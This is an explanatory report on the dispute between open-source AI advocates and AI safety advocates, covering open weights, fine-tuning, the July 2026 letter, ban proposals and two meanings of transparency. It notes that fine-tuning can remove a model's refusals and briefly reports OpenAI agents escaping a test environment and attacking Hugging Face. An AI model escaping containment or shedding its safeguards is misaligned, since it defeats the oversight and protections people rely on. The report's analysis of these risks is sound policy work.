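# Open-source AI advocates and AI safety advocates: where they agree and where they conflict

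## What is being argued over, and who is arguing

Companies, researchers, campaigners and governments disagree about whether anyone should be free to download powerful AI models. Openness advocates argue that freely downloadable models protect against concentrated power and hidden flaws. Safety advocates, whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI, point out that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The dispute is about a decade old. In the summer of 2026, Washington debated a ban on open models and decided against it, according to *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

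### Weights and fine-tuning

People who download a model get its weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that it learns in training. A language model converts text into numbers, multiplies these by its weights in layer after layer, and calculates a probability for each fragment of a word that might come next. Training starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them gradually, over an enormous body of text, to make the fragment that actually comes next more probable. Although copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts.

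Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples, usually far fewer than it was first trained on. A legal publisher can fine-tune a model to draft contracts, and speakers of a minority language can adapt one that handles their language badly. Models also learn to refuse dangerous requests through training, and anyone who has the weights can fine-tune a model to stop refusing. The same procedure therefore provides the flexibility that openness advocates value and allows the misuse that safety advocates fear.

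### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host. A current example is Claude Fable 5.2, which the American company Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. Customers reach it through a chat application or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. They pay by the amount of text, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) notes that they cannot download the model.

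Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own or rented machines, and alter them. One such model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026. People often loosely call these models "open source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argue that the phrase overstates how much most developers disclose, since they usually keep the training data and much of the code private.

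The strict sense comes from the Open Source Initiative, which has kept the standard definition of open-source software since 1998. Under its definition for AI, everyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must supply the parameters (the weights and other learned settings), the full code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot lawfully or practically share, provided they describe it completely. Few well-known releases meet this standard. Mozilla checked sixteen notable ones in August 2026 and found none that supplied the data information. K2 Horizon, a family of six models from the Abu Dhabi research institute IFM, aims to meet it. According to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source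 models with training data, code*, IFM published the weights, data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved part-way through training) in September 2026.

Without the training data, some experiments are impossible. Using Olmo, a fully open model from the American research institute Ai2, researchers inserted new information into the training data and watched the model memorise or forget it. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes this experiment as possible only with full access, not just the weights.

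The boundaries between the three categories are blurred. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning through their API while keeping the weights private. Licences for open models also vary. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture to an AI safety class at Harvard, notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek attaches almost no conditions to its models, whereas Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires larger businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement. He does not count licences like Moonshot's as open source.

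### What a developer can still do after release

A developer that runs its own service sees users' requests. Anthropic automatically screens them for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can close offenders' accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Such a developer can also fix a flaw for every user by patching its own servers, or withdraw the model.

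Developers lose control over how a model is used once they publish its weights. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI warned that determined attackers could fine-tune the two models to get past their refusals, and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. It can publish a better version, but nobody has to switch. Safety tests also become less informative. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger and colleagues (2023) argued that safe behaviour observed under restricted access may not hold once outsiders can circumvent the safeguards and train in new abilities.

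Developers have only weak control over open models after release. Sites such as Hugging Face, where most developers publish their models, can delete a model's page. Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users, but not anyone who has a copy or knows someone who does. Licences can forbid certain uses, but they are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models despite an explicit prohibition. Control over closed models is also imperfect. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, say only that developers can restrict access "in theory", and a thief who copied a closed model's weights would escape all of these controls. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025.

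### The openness advocates

The oldest part of this camp comes from software. The Free Software Foundation, founded in 1985, holds that people have a right to control the programs they run. The Open Source Initiative began in 1998 with the more practical claim that open development produces better software. Followers of both traditions tend to judge an AI model by what it leaves users free to do. The Open Source Initiative therefore gives open-weight models only qualified praise, because users can run and adjust them but cannot fully study them.

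A second group builds models in the open for research. It includes Ai2, the volunteer collective EleutherAI and the BigScience project, which trained the BLOOM model in 2022. Many of the models these builders need are small. Ai2's newest release, presented in *Introducing Olmicro* on 30 November 2026, consists of five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, meant for researchers with modest computers. The largest K2 Horizon model, by comparison, has 375 billion parameters. A rule that covered only the most capable systems would not affect most of this work, but it would immediately affect a builder who wants to compete at the frontier.

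Some firms have a commercial interest in open models. Every downloaded model needs a chip to run on, and Nvidia sells most of those chips. Meta earns its money from advertising, so giving models away costs it little and hurts rivals who charge for theirs. *The Great AI Rift*, an NDTV opinion piece, makes both points and describes how Meta built its following on the downloadable Llama models, launched Muse Spark as a closed flagship in April 2026, and then returned to open releases. By October it had published a version of that model, Muse Spark Open. The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play* interprets this release as an effort to keep American models competitive with Chinese ones.

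Lambert, who helped build Olmo, sorts supporters of open-source AI by motive: profit, scientific understanding, fear of concentrated power, and a belief that no one is entitled to control the technology. People with these different motives can sign the same letter and still want different laws. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* objects to government favouring either open or closed development. The conservative Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a more interventionist plan, in which leading companies would get relief from antitrust law in return for publishing the weights of capable models on a schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation, a condition many safety advocates would welcome.

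### The safety advocates

The AI safety camp consists of alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend; institutes that work on extreme risks; and campaigners who want to pause the development of more powerful AI. The campaigners care least about whether a model is open or closed, because they also oppose the next closed flagship. The institutes tend to want conditions on the release of open models. Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, want developers to publish weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks, with stricter tests for more capable models.

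Anthropic is the company closest to the safety camp. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that Anthropic's head of international business, Guillaume Princen, has said open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Openness advocates regularly point out that Anthropic also sells access to closed models. The suspicion that commercial interest shapes its position is fair and applies equally to Nvidia, but it does not show who is right about the risk. Keeping its best models closed also does not make a company a safety advocate, since Google and OpenAI would have commercial reasons to do so even if the models were harmless.

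Scott Alexander, a blogger with long ties to the AI safety movement, suggests that fewer safety advocates actively oppose open weights than their opponents tend to assume. He looked for the other side after a group of technology companies signed an open letter in favour of open weights in July 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he reported that most safety organisations had stayed "quietly neutral" and that he knew of none that made the issue a centrepiece. This is one insider's impression, and he asked readers to correct it. He doubts that open weights can last, but he would not use political capital on a ban, because he expects criminal misuse to start small enough for governments to react in time. He would rather use it to prevent a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which he thinks would come without such a warning.

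Some people belong to both camps. Elizabeth Seger led the 2023 paper on the dangers of releasing highly capable models, and in October 2026 she explained in *Media Monitor* that the clearest argument for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power. The two statements are compatible. EleutherAI does alignment research and publishes weights so that others can do it too, and one of its founders, Connor Leahy, later campaigned for a halt to the race towards superintelligence. Lambert gives safety as one of his reasons for building open models. Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) starts from the risks and concludes that the United States should develop safer open-weight models of its own, since most capable open-weight models are now Chinese. Seger, Kapoor and Bommasani, who approach the question differently, were all in the writing group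 of the *International AI Safety Report*.

### From 2015 to 2026

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit that promised to publish its research and share its patents with the world. Some in the safety movement objected even then. Alexander, who was one of them, explains that they imagined AI as a set of algorithms that could leak, letting anyone with a copy improve it. Nobody yet knew how much computing power the work would take. OpenAI released the weights of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, then released no other language model's weights for six years. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week copies were circulating on file-sharing networks. In July it offered Llama 2 to almost everyone. In 2024 the Californian legislature passed SB 1047, a bill sponsored by safety groups that would have made developers of the most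 expensive models write safety plans, keep the means to shut a model down and face liability for catastrophic harm. Many openness advocates feared that developers would be held responsible for what others did with downloaded copies. They remained opposed even after amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, with weights that anyone could download and results that matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests. In August OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, the industry published its open letter, and OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Each camp found support for its position in the attack. The attackers were a closed developer's systems, and Hugging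 Face defended itself with open models because, as a technology executive told Cybernews, it could not get access to sufficiently capable frontier models.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Much of this dispute is about facts that people can measure, though sometimes badly, such as how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whether any safeguard survives fine-tuning, and whether attackers gain much from a new release. Other parts are about values, such as whether a company or a government should decide who may use a powerful technology, and how much danger a society should accept for the sake of its members' independence. Experiments can't settle these questions. To tell which kind of disagreement an argument involves, a reader can ask whether the two camps would still disagree if they accepted the same measurements.

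The release of gpt-oss raised questions about both the evidence of risk and how much risk to accept. Before publishing, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model for harm, as an attacker might, and found that it stayed below the company's "High" level of dangerous capability in biology, chemistry and hacking. On most of the biological tests, existing open models came close to the tuned model without any such tuning. These comparisons help estimate marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already make possible. OpenAI concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), however, interprets OpenAI's research as showing that the release could add new biological capabilities. Both can be true if the addition is small. Better tests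 might narrow the estimate, but whether to accept a small addition depends on how much risk one will tolerate, and on whether one judges each release separately or, as Bengio and colleagues advise, considers the cumulative risk.

Forecasts are harder to classify. Alexander's case for waiting depends on misuse growing gradually, and the case against concentrated power depends on what a few companies or states would do with a monopoly they do not yet have. These are factual claims that events will, in principle, confirm or refute. But a government that must act before the next release cannot wait for that evidence, so its decision will depend partly on which mistake it would rather risk.

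## What each side has put in writing

In July 2026, companies on both sides of the dispute published their positions within days of each other. The release of Kimi K3 had alarmed Silicon Valley, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories it accused of distillation (training a model on the outputs of a more advanced one). The alarm over Kimi K3 prompted Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The letter had 35 signatories at first (Krikorian, 2026, *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*) and 235 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, Hugging Face and Mozilla signed. Google and OpenAI abstained at first but joined over the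 weekend. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on Monday 27 July.

### Where the letter and the reply agree

The signatories want policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared data sets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They do not promise to publish any models themselves.

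Amodei agrees with much of their case. He repeats, almost word for word, their claims that open weights expand access to the AI economy, strengthen competition and give customers greater control, adding only that competition improves "at least for some use cases". In his reply on Anthropic's website, he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

They also agree that developers lose control of weights once they release them, which is the point safety advocates raise most often. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Amodei likewise writes that nobody can withdraw released weights and that monitoring their use is very difficult.

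Neither side wants a ban, but their reasons differ. The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models. Amodei argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to operate as legitimate American businesses. He worries most about authoritarian governments, and thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a lab trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military.

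The signatories and Amodei both want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for abuses of distillation, but they agree less than this wording suggests. The signatories mainly defend distillation as a normal technique and warn against sweeping restrictions on it. Amodei wants to "crack down" on industrial-scale operations that, he says, bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. He also wants to stop sales of powerful chips to China. Since most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, these two measures would probably reduce the supply of capable open models without banning any.

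### The two claims Amodei disputes

Amodei reads the letter as asserting that open-weight models necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely in both cases.

The letter's signatories wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, that many researchers can examine an open model and develop safeguards for it, and that open models broaden defensive capability. They did not write "necessarily" or directly compare the gains to defenders with the gains to attackers, so Amodei is disputing a stronger version of their argument. A reader could easily take the letter to make that stronger argument, though, because the signatories say nothing about what attackers gain from open models.

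Each side also chose an example that suits its case, and both could be right about their own field. The signatories wrote about cybersecurity, where a defender can use a model to find a flaw and then fix it. Amodei wrote about biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case, such as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid vaccines into use.

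Amodei wants to settle such questions by requiring all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to be tested before release. He would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. Testing could show whether a model helps a novice make a virus, but not how quickly a country could manufacture vaccines, so it would answer only part of the question about attackers and defenders.

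The letter's signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which could mean harms that have already happened or harms shown in tests. The first reading conflicts with testing before release, and the two sides could accept every measurement and still disagree about it. Under the second, they may have little left to argue about.

Amodei does not explain in the body of his reply what should happen to a model that fails. MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that mandatory reviews are ineffective unless the government bans models that fail them. He would enforce the ban through cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face. He accepts that this would not reach offshore services, so he wants cooperation with China to address them.

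### What openness advocates wrote earlier

The 2026 signatories conceded more than openness advocates had in 2023. That year, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* acknowledged that bad actors can abuse open models but added that the same is true of proprietary technology. It did not mention that a developer cannot recall an open model. Its signatories called openness "an antidote, not a poison", citing earlier technology that they believed public access and scrutiny had repeatedly made safer.

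The statement attracted 1,821 signatures. The first signatories included the Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa, the Meta scientist Yann LeCun, ministers from France and Taiwan, and many academics and campaigners. This group was broader than the companies that signed in 2026, but it had less to agree on. The signatories acknowledged that they held different views about how developers should manage and release open models. They mainly objected to the idea that tight proprietary control is the *only* way to prevent society-wide harm, which leaves room for the view that a few models are too dangerous to publish. In March 2024 Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, urged the White House and Congress to use "great caution" in deciding whether and how to regulate the publication of open models, which falls short of opposing all regulation.

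### Who has asked for a ban

Seven documents published between 2023 and 2026 call for limits or tests that would apply to open-weight models, but none calls for a ban on all such models. They include Anthropic's reply and an article by MacCarthy, who calls a general ban "a terrible idea".

Three of the others would restrict release according to how dangerous a model is. Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that developers should not open-source some highly capable models, "at least not initially". Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered scheme with stricter tests for more capable models. A personal blog post, *Frontier open-source and open-weight LLMs should be heavily regulated* (2026), calls for licences and controlled distribution for frontier models.

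The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to be catastrophic, wrote the remaining two. In March 2024 it told the US Commerce Department that developers should not widely release the weights of models that can meaningfully help people cause significant harm (MIRI, 2024). An evaluator would attempt dangerous tasks with the model, using every feasible enhancement, and would clear it if it gave no meaningful help. But MIRI wrote that nobody can reliably rule out capabilities even after training, and that later fine-tuning could add them. Applied strictly, the rule might therefore block almost any powerful model. MIRI did not think the models of that time posed catastrophic risks, and it considered their value to outside safety researchers an important reason to make them more open.

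MIRI's other proposal is a draft treaty that limits training instead of release. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States, China and other members prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. That would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) and the larger gpt-oss model (about 5 × 10²⁴), whether or not anyone planned to release them. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026).

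The drafters do not try to recall existing open models, because they think it is not feasible to stop people using them. They would limit further training of such models to 10²³ calculations. Inspections would begin at 10²², a level that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to reach. Those chips together cost about $500,000 in 2025, so most ordinary fine-tuning would probably continue without oversight. The treaty would be much harder on groups that hope to build competitive open models. It would also restrict research on decentralised training, which spreads training over many separate computers. Prime Intellect and Nous Research, which both signed the July letter, work on decentralised training.

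PauseAI and ControlAI campaign to stop the development of more powerful AI. PauseAI wants a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general systems, and ControlAI wants a prohibition on superintelligence. Either measure would prevent the open release of the models it covers by preventing their training.

Some American officials came closer to a ban than any of these organisations did. According to MacCarthy, they suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. The blog post that asks for licences also reports, citing TechCrunch, that OpenAI has supported banning access to certain models linked to China on national security grounds. If this second-hand report is right, OpenAI, which signed the July letter, had asked for something closer to a ban than any safety organisation had.

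Scott Alexander's claim that most safety organisations are "quietly neutral" is therefore partly right. Their documents support his observation that no group makes open weights its central issue. He also wrote in Astral Codex Ten that a few have proposed policies incompatible with open weights but treat this as collateral damage. MIRI's treaty fits that description, but in its 2024 submission MIRI directly opposes some releases, as do Seger's and Özcan's groups. Whether *most* organisations are neutral is harder to check, since a neutral organisation has little reason to publish anything on the subject.

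Conditional positions like these will become more restrictive as models improve. Alexander reports that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. An organisation that accepts today's models but opposes dangerous ones could then oppose most new frontier releases without changing its position. The point at which a release becomes too dangerous also depends on the world's defences. The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* predicts many deaths if developers publish models that can help with biological weapons, but suggests that much better screening of orders for synthetic DNA could reduce the risk.

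### Who gains from openness and from restrictions

Closed laboratories would benefit from restrictions on their cheaper rivals. Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, cites its estimate that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect about 4% of the money. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, has accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business model. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but denies that this was ever his goal.

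Krikorian says he is not alleging bad faith, but he finds it notable that the loudest safety arguments arrived around the time models became cheap enough for the real competition to move to the software built around them. He also reports that Amodei told Congress three years earlier, when open models were much less of a commercial threat, that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". That weakens Krikorian's point in Anthropic's case. Two of the critics interviewed for Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* think the companies hold their safety views sincerely and also profit from them. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, believes many of the safety concerns are "very genuinely held" but does not want the companies to form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, attributes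 the companies' calls to slow AI development to a mixture of safety concerns and "commercial anxiety".

On the other side, several signatories besides Nvidia earn money when people run open models. AMD and Intel also make chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent them out, and smaller signatories such as Together AI and Fireworks AI charge customers to run open models for them. Companies that publish weights may also have gained from the campaign. MacCarthy reports that the administration's voluntary safety reviews apparently exclude open-weight models, and attributes this partly to lobbying led by Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association. He points out that Meta could then release the weights of its next Muse Spark model without the review a closed model would face.

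Both charges are plausible, and they are a good reason not to let either group write the tests.

### What a signature can show

OpenAI's signature on the letter does not show how much weight the company gives to the risks of powerful open-weight models. In an earlier comment to the US government, OpenAI praised open weights for helping research and letting people run models on their own devices, but added that keeping its best models behind an API had let it deal with risks it discovered after release. In the week of the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI signed the letter within days. These positions are compatible, since a company can warn about a risk and still oppose premature restrictions.

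A company's signature also does not show what its staff think. On 28 July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies published another letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Willison lists Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signatories.

Admissions that go against people's own interests are better evidence. The July signatories had a commercial reason to play down the loss of control over released weights, but they acknowledged it anyway. Amodei's business competes with free models, yet he called the harmless ones a public good. MIRI accepted that limiting access to weights has its own risks, because it would hamper outside safety research. Actions that required a sacrifice would be stronger evidence still. Google and OpenAI gave up very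 little by signing the letter, since both can support other companies' right to publish weights while keeping those of their own best models private.

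## Two meanings of transparency

Open-source advocates and safety advocates both ask AI developers for more transparency, but they mean different things by it. Open-source advocates want developers to release a model's weights, code and training data so that anyone can inspect them, because they worry about hidden flaws and researchers need the model itself to find those. Safety advocates worry that a company may be taking dangerous risks, perhaps with a system it has never released, and outsiders can't learn this by inspecting a model. They therefore want companies to publish their risk policies and test results, report incidents, protect staff who speak out, and give outside evaluators access before release.

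### What openness advocates want to see

The Open Source Initiative's definition is a demanding test of transparency mainly because of its rules on data. Developers must explain where their data came from and how they selected, labelled and filtered it, and must tell others where to get any that is public or for sale. The Initiative also says developers should not call their weights "open source" unless they supply this information and the training code.

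The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, prefers to grade models on a scale. The foundation's AI branch divides 17 components of a release into three classes in LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024):

- Class III, the lowest, requires the model's architecture, final weights, a technical report, test results, a model card (a short account of the model's uses and performance) and a data card (a summary of the training data).
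- Class II adds the code for training, running and testing the model, and the test data.
- Class I adds a research paper, the training data itself, the code that prepared it, and copies of the weights from intermediate stages of training.

Most developers stop near the bottom of this scale. In the talk *Practical Tools for Facilitating Openness in AI R&D*, Linux Foundation researcher Osborne (2025) observed that developers release little beyond the weights.

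A developer could fully meet the Open Source Initiative's definition without testing whether its model can help someone build a weapon, because the definition concerns how to rebuild and change a system, not what harm it might do. The Linux Foundation's framework goes slightly further by recommending, but not requiring, that a model card cover risks and mitigations. It has no requirements about incidents, staff or models the developer does not release.

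### What safety advocates want to see

Safety advocates ask most about those missing subjects. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, regularly grades AI companies. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), it sent companies 16 questions about whistleblowing policies, six about outside safety testing before release, three about models in internal use and nine about safety practices. A company could give good answers to all of them without publishing any weights.

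Many companies have been slow to disclose even simple documents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) noted that, of the companies assessed, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI did so after journalists revealed that the policy restricted what departing staff could say about the company.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers both meanings. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 about the resources that went into a model, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about what happens after release. The indicators include training data, code and computing power, as well as risk thresholds, the names of outside testers, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. A developer gets one point for publishing its weights and another for describing how it stops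 people from stealing or leaking them.

### GLM-5.3 and Claude 4 compared

The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters, in August 2026. Anthropic released Claude 4, a closed model, in May 2025 with a long system card, which reports how the company tested the model and what risks it found. The table below applies both lists to both models. The Claude 4 entries come from Wan and colleagues, except for the row on whistleblowing. Z.ai did not respond to their invitation, so most of the GLM-5.3 entries come from Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026).

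| What outsiders can see | GLM-5.3 | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | No |
| Training data | No description on the model card | 3 of 12 points for how Anthropic acquired it; none of 5 for its size, contents and availability |
| Training code | None on the model card | No |
| Ability tests | Scores on 16 benchmarks, with detailed settings | Scores, but not the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests |
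| Risk tests before release | Hacking scores only | Yes |
| Outside testers | Security firms tested the model; no findings on the model card | Names of the contracted testers |
| Evidence that safeguards work | None on the model card | Yes, but outsiders cannot reproduce it |
| Full whistleblowing policy, July 2025 | No | No |

GLM-5.3 does best on the items that matter most to openness advocates but does not meet their standards. It fails the Open Source Initiative's definition because it lacks information about the training data, and it would need a data card to reach even the Linux Foundation's lowest class. Claude 4 does badly on almost everything in the top half of the table and much better in the bottom half.

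The two models are more than a year apart, and a model card is usually shorter than a system card, so the comparison is a little unfair to Z.ai. Wan and colleagues made a closer comparison. They scored DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, against the same indicators as Claude 4, and gathered the information on both companies themselves. DeepSeek earned at least seven of the 34 points for the resources behind its model, and Anthropic earned three. DeepSeek also scored higher on basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture, with three points to Anthropic's one. Anthropic scored higher on risks (three points to one), safeguards (four to one) and monitoring after release, where it earned four of the seven points and DeepSeek earned none.

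Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 also shows why public weights do not replace disclosure by the company. Z.ai wrote on the model card that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", and reported that it had more than doubled its predecessor's scores on tests of exploiting software flaws. The company then withheld the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anyone can now test GLM-5.3, but the model card contains neither the partners' findings nor the standard the model had to meet. Outsiders therefore cannot use the card to judge whether Z.ai was right to publish the weights, and they could run their own tests only after the weights were public.

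### How companies score

The average score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The drop overstates the decline in transparency because Wan and colleagues replaced most of the 100 indicators, made others stricter and left only nine unchanged. Still, some companies had stopped disclosing information they once disclosed. Companies were also less willing to take part, with seven preparing their own reports, compared with 14 the year before.

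Openness advocates can point out that the five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones on average, both overall and in each of the three groups of indicators. But two companies account for this lead. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and AI21 Labs scored 66. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, while the closed developers averaged about 35. These three have much more influence than IBM or AI21 Labs among people who build on open models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, therefore concludes that openness correlates with transparency but is not sufficient for it.

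IBM's score is good evidence that a company can satisfy both camps. IBM published its model's weights, the code to train and run the model, full information about its data, and a risk evaluation that outsiders can reproduce. The score is weaker evidence that a company at the frontier would do the same. IBM estimated that its model cost about $10 million in total, far less than a leading model costs, and it had less to lose by revealing its methods. Wan and colleagues found that developers disclosed the least about computing power when their models were thought to use the most.

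The Future of Life Institute's grades favour closed developers more clearly. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic a C+ and Z.ai a D in December 2025. In the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic kept its C+, the best grade of the nine companies, and DeepSeek failed, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute belongs to the safety camp, and its grades reflect its priorities. It warned in 2025 that it judged companies on self-governance and information-sharing, which are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. But Mistral, a European company, and xAI, an American one, also failed, so culture doesn't fully explain the low grades.

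### What weights do not reveal

A person who downloads a model's weights cannot tell from them what data the developer trained it on. This matters for evaluating models as well as for copyright. If the training data included questions from a benchmark, the model's score on that benchmark will overstate its ability, and nobody can check for this properly without the data. None of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their tests.

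Weights also contain no record of how people use a model. Anthropic has published an analysis of a million conversations on its own service. Developers of open-weight models cannot see how people use downloaded copies, so they cannot publish a similar analysis of that use. They can still report on their own services, but DeepSeek did not do so in enough detail to earn any of the five points for usage data.

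The most important gap for safety advocates is the lack of information about what a developer does with models it has not released. A company could publish a good open-weight model and use a much more capable one internally to write code or do research. Inspecting the published model would reveal nothing about the internal one, including how many copies were running or what they had access to. This matters a great deal to people who think the worst accidents might happen inside AI companies, and less to people whose main concern is having a model they can control themselves.

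Even what weights do reveal is not equally available to everyone. At two bytes per parameter, GLM-5.3's weights take up about 1.5 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory can hold. A university with a small budget may be able to download the model but not run it at full size. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint publication by Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, accepts that the benefits of outside scrutiny depend on whether people have the skills and coordination to act on what they find.

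### What company disclosures do not allow

A system card reports what a company found, but readers usually cannot verify the findings. Of the 13 companies in the transparency index, only IBM released a risk evaluation that others could reproduce, and none released reproducible tests of its safeguards. Anthropic published more about risks than most, but readers could not reproduce those results.

Outside evaluators help, but how much they learn depends on their access to the model. Tse and colleagues explain that testing a model through its inputs and outputs gives only a lower bound on its worst behaviour. Evaluators learn more when they can alter the weights, as an attacker might. A company could give trusted evaluators this kind of access without publishing anything, which is the idea behind structured access. The public would then have to trust both the evaluators and whoever chose them.

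Companies can also change the policies they publish. Reviewers for the summer 2026 AI Safety Index said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems approached certain danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Openness advocates can fairly reply that nobody can quietly rewrite weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Publishing the commitments did not make the companies keep them, but the reviewers could notice the retreat only because the earlier promises were public.

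### Demands that serve both meanings

The most obvious reform that would help both camps is for companies to publish the code and prompts they use to test their models. Openness advocates could then check developers' claims, and safety advocates would have better evidence of risk. Outsiders could rerun every test in full on an open-weight model, but for a closed model they would still depend on the company's service, which the company can change or withdraw.

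Better information about training data would also help both sides. The Open Source Initiative requires developers to explain how they filtered their data so that others can build a similar system. Safety researchers want the same explanation so that outsiders can check whether a developer removed hazardous material before training, which Tse and colleagues consider one of the most durable protections available for open-weight models.

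Z.ai and Concordia AI also recommend that developers release detailed model cards, technical reports and evaluation data alongside weights, and give auditors full access before release. They want model cards to state whether a model does extended reasoning before it answers, whether anyone monitors that reasoning, and what risk remains. These recommendations came out after GLM-5.3, so Z.ai's next model card will be an early test of whether it follows them. Some lawmakers have proposed legal protection for outside testers, which would help people examining either kind of model.

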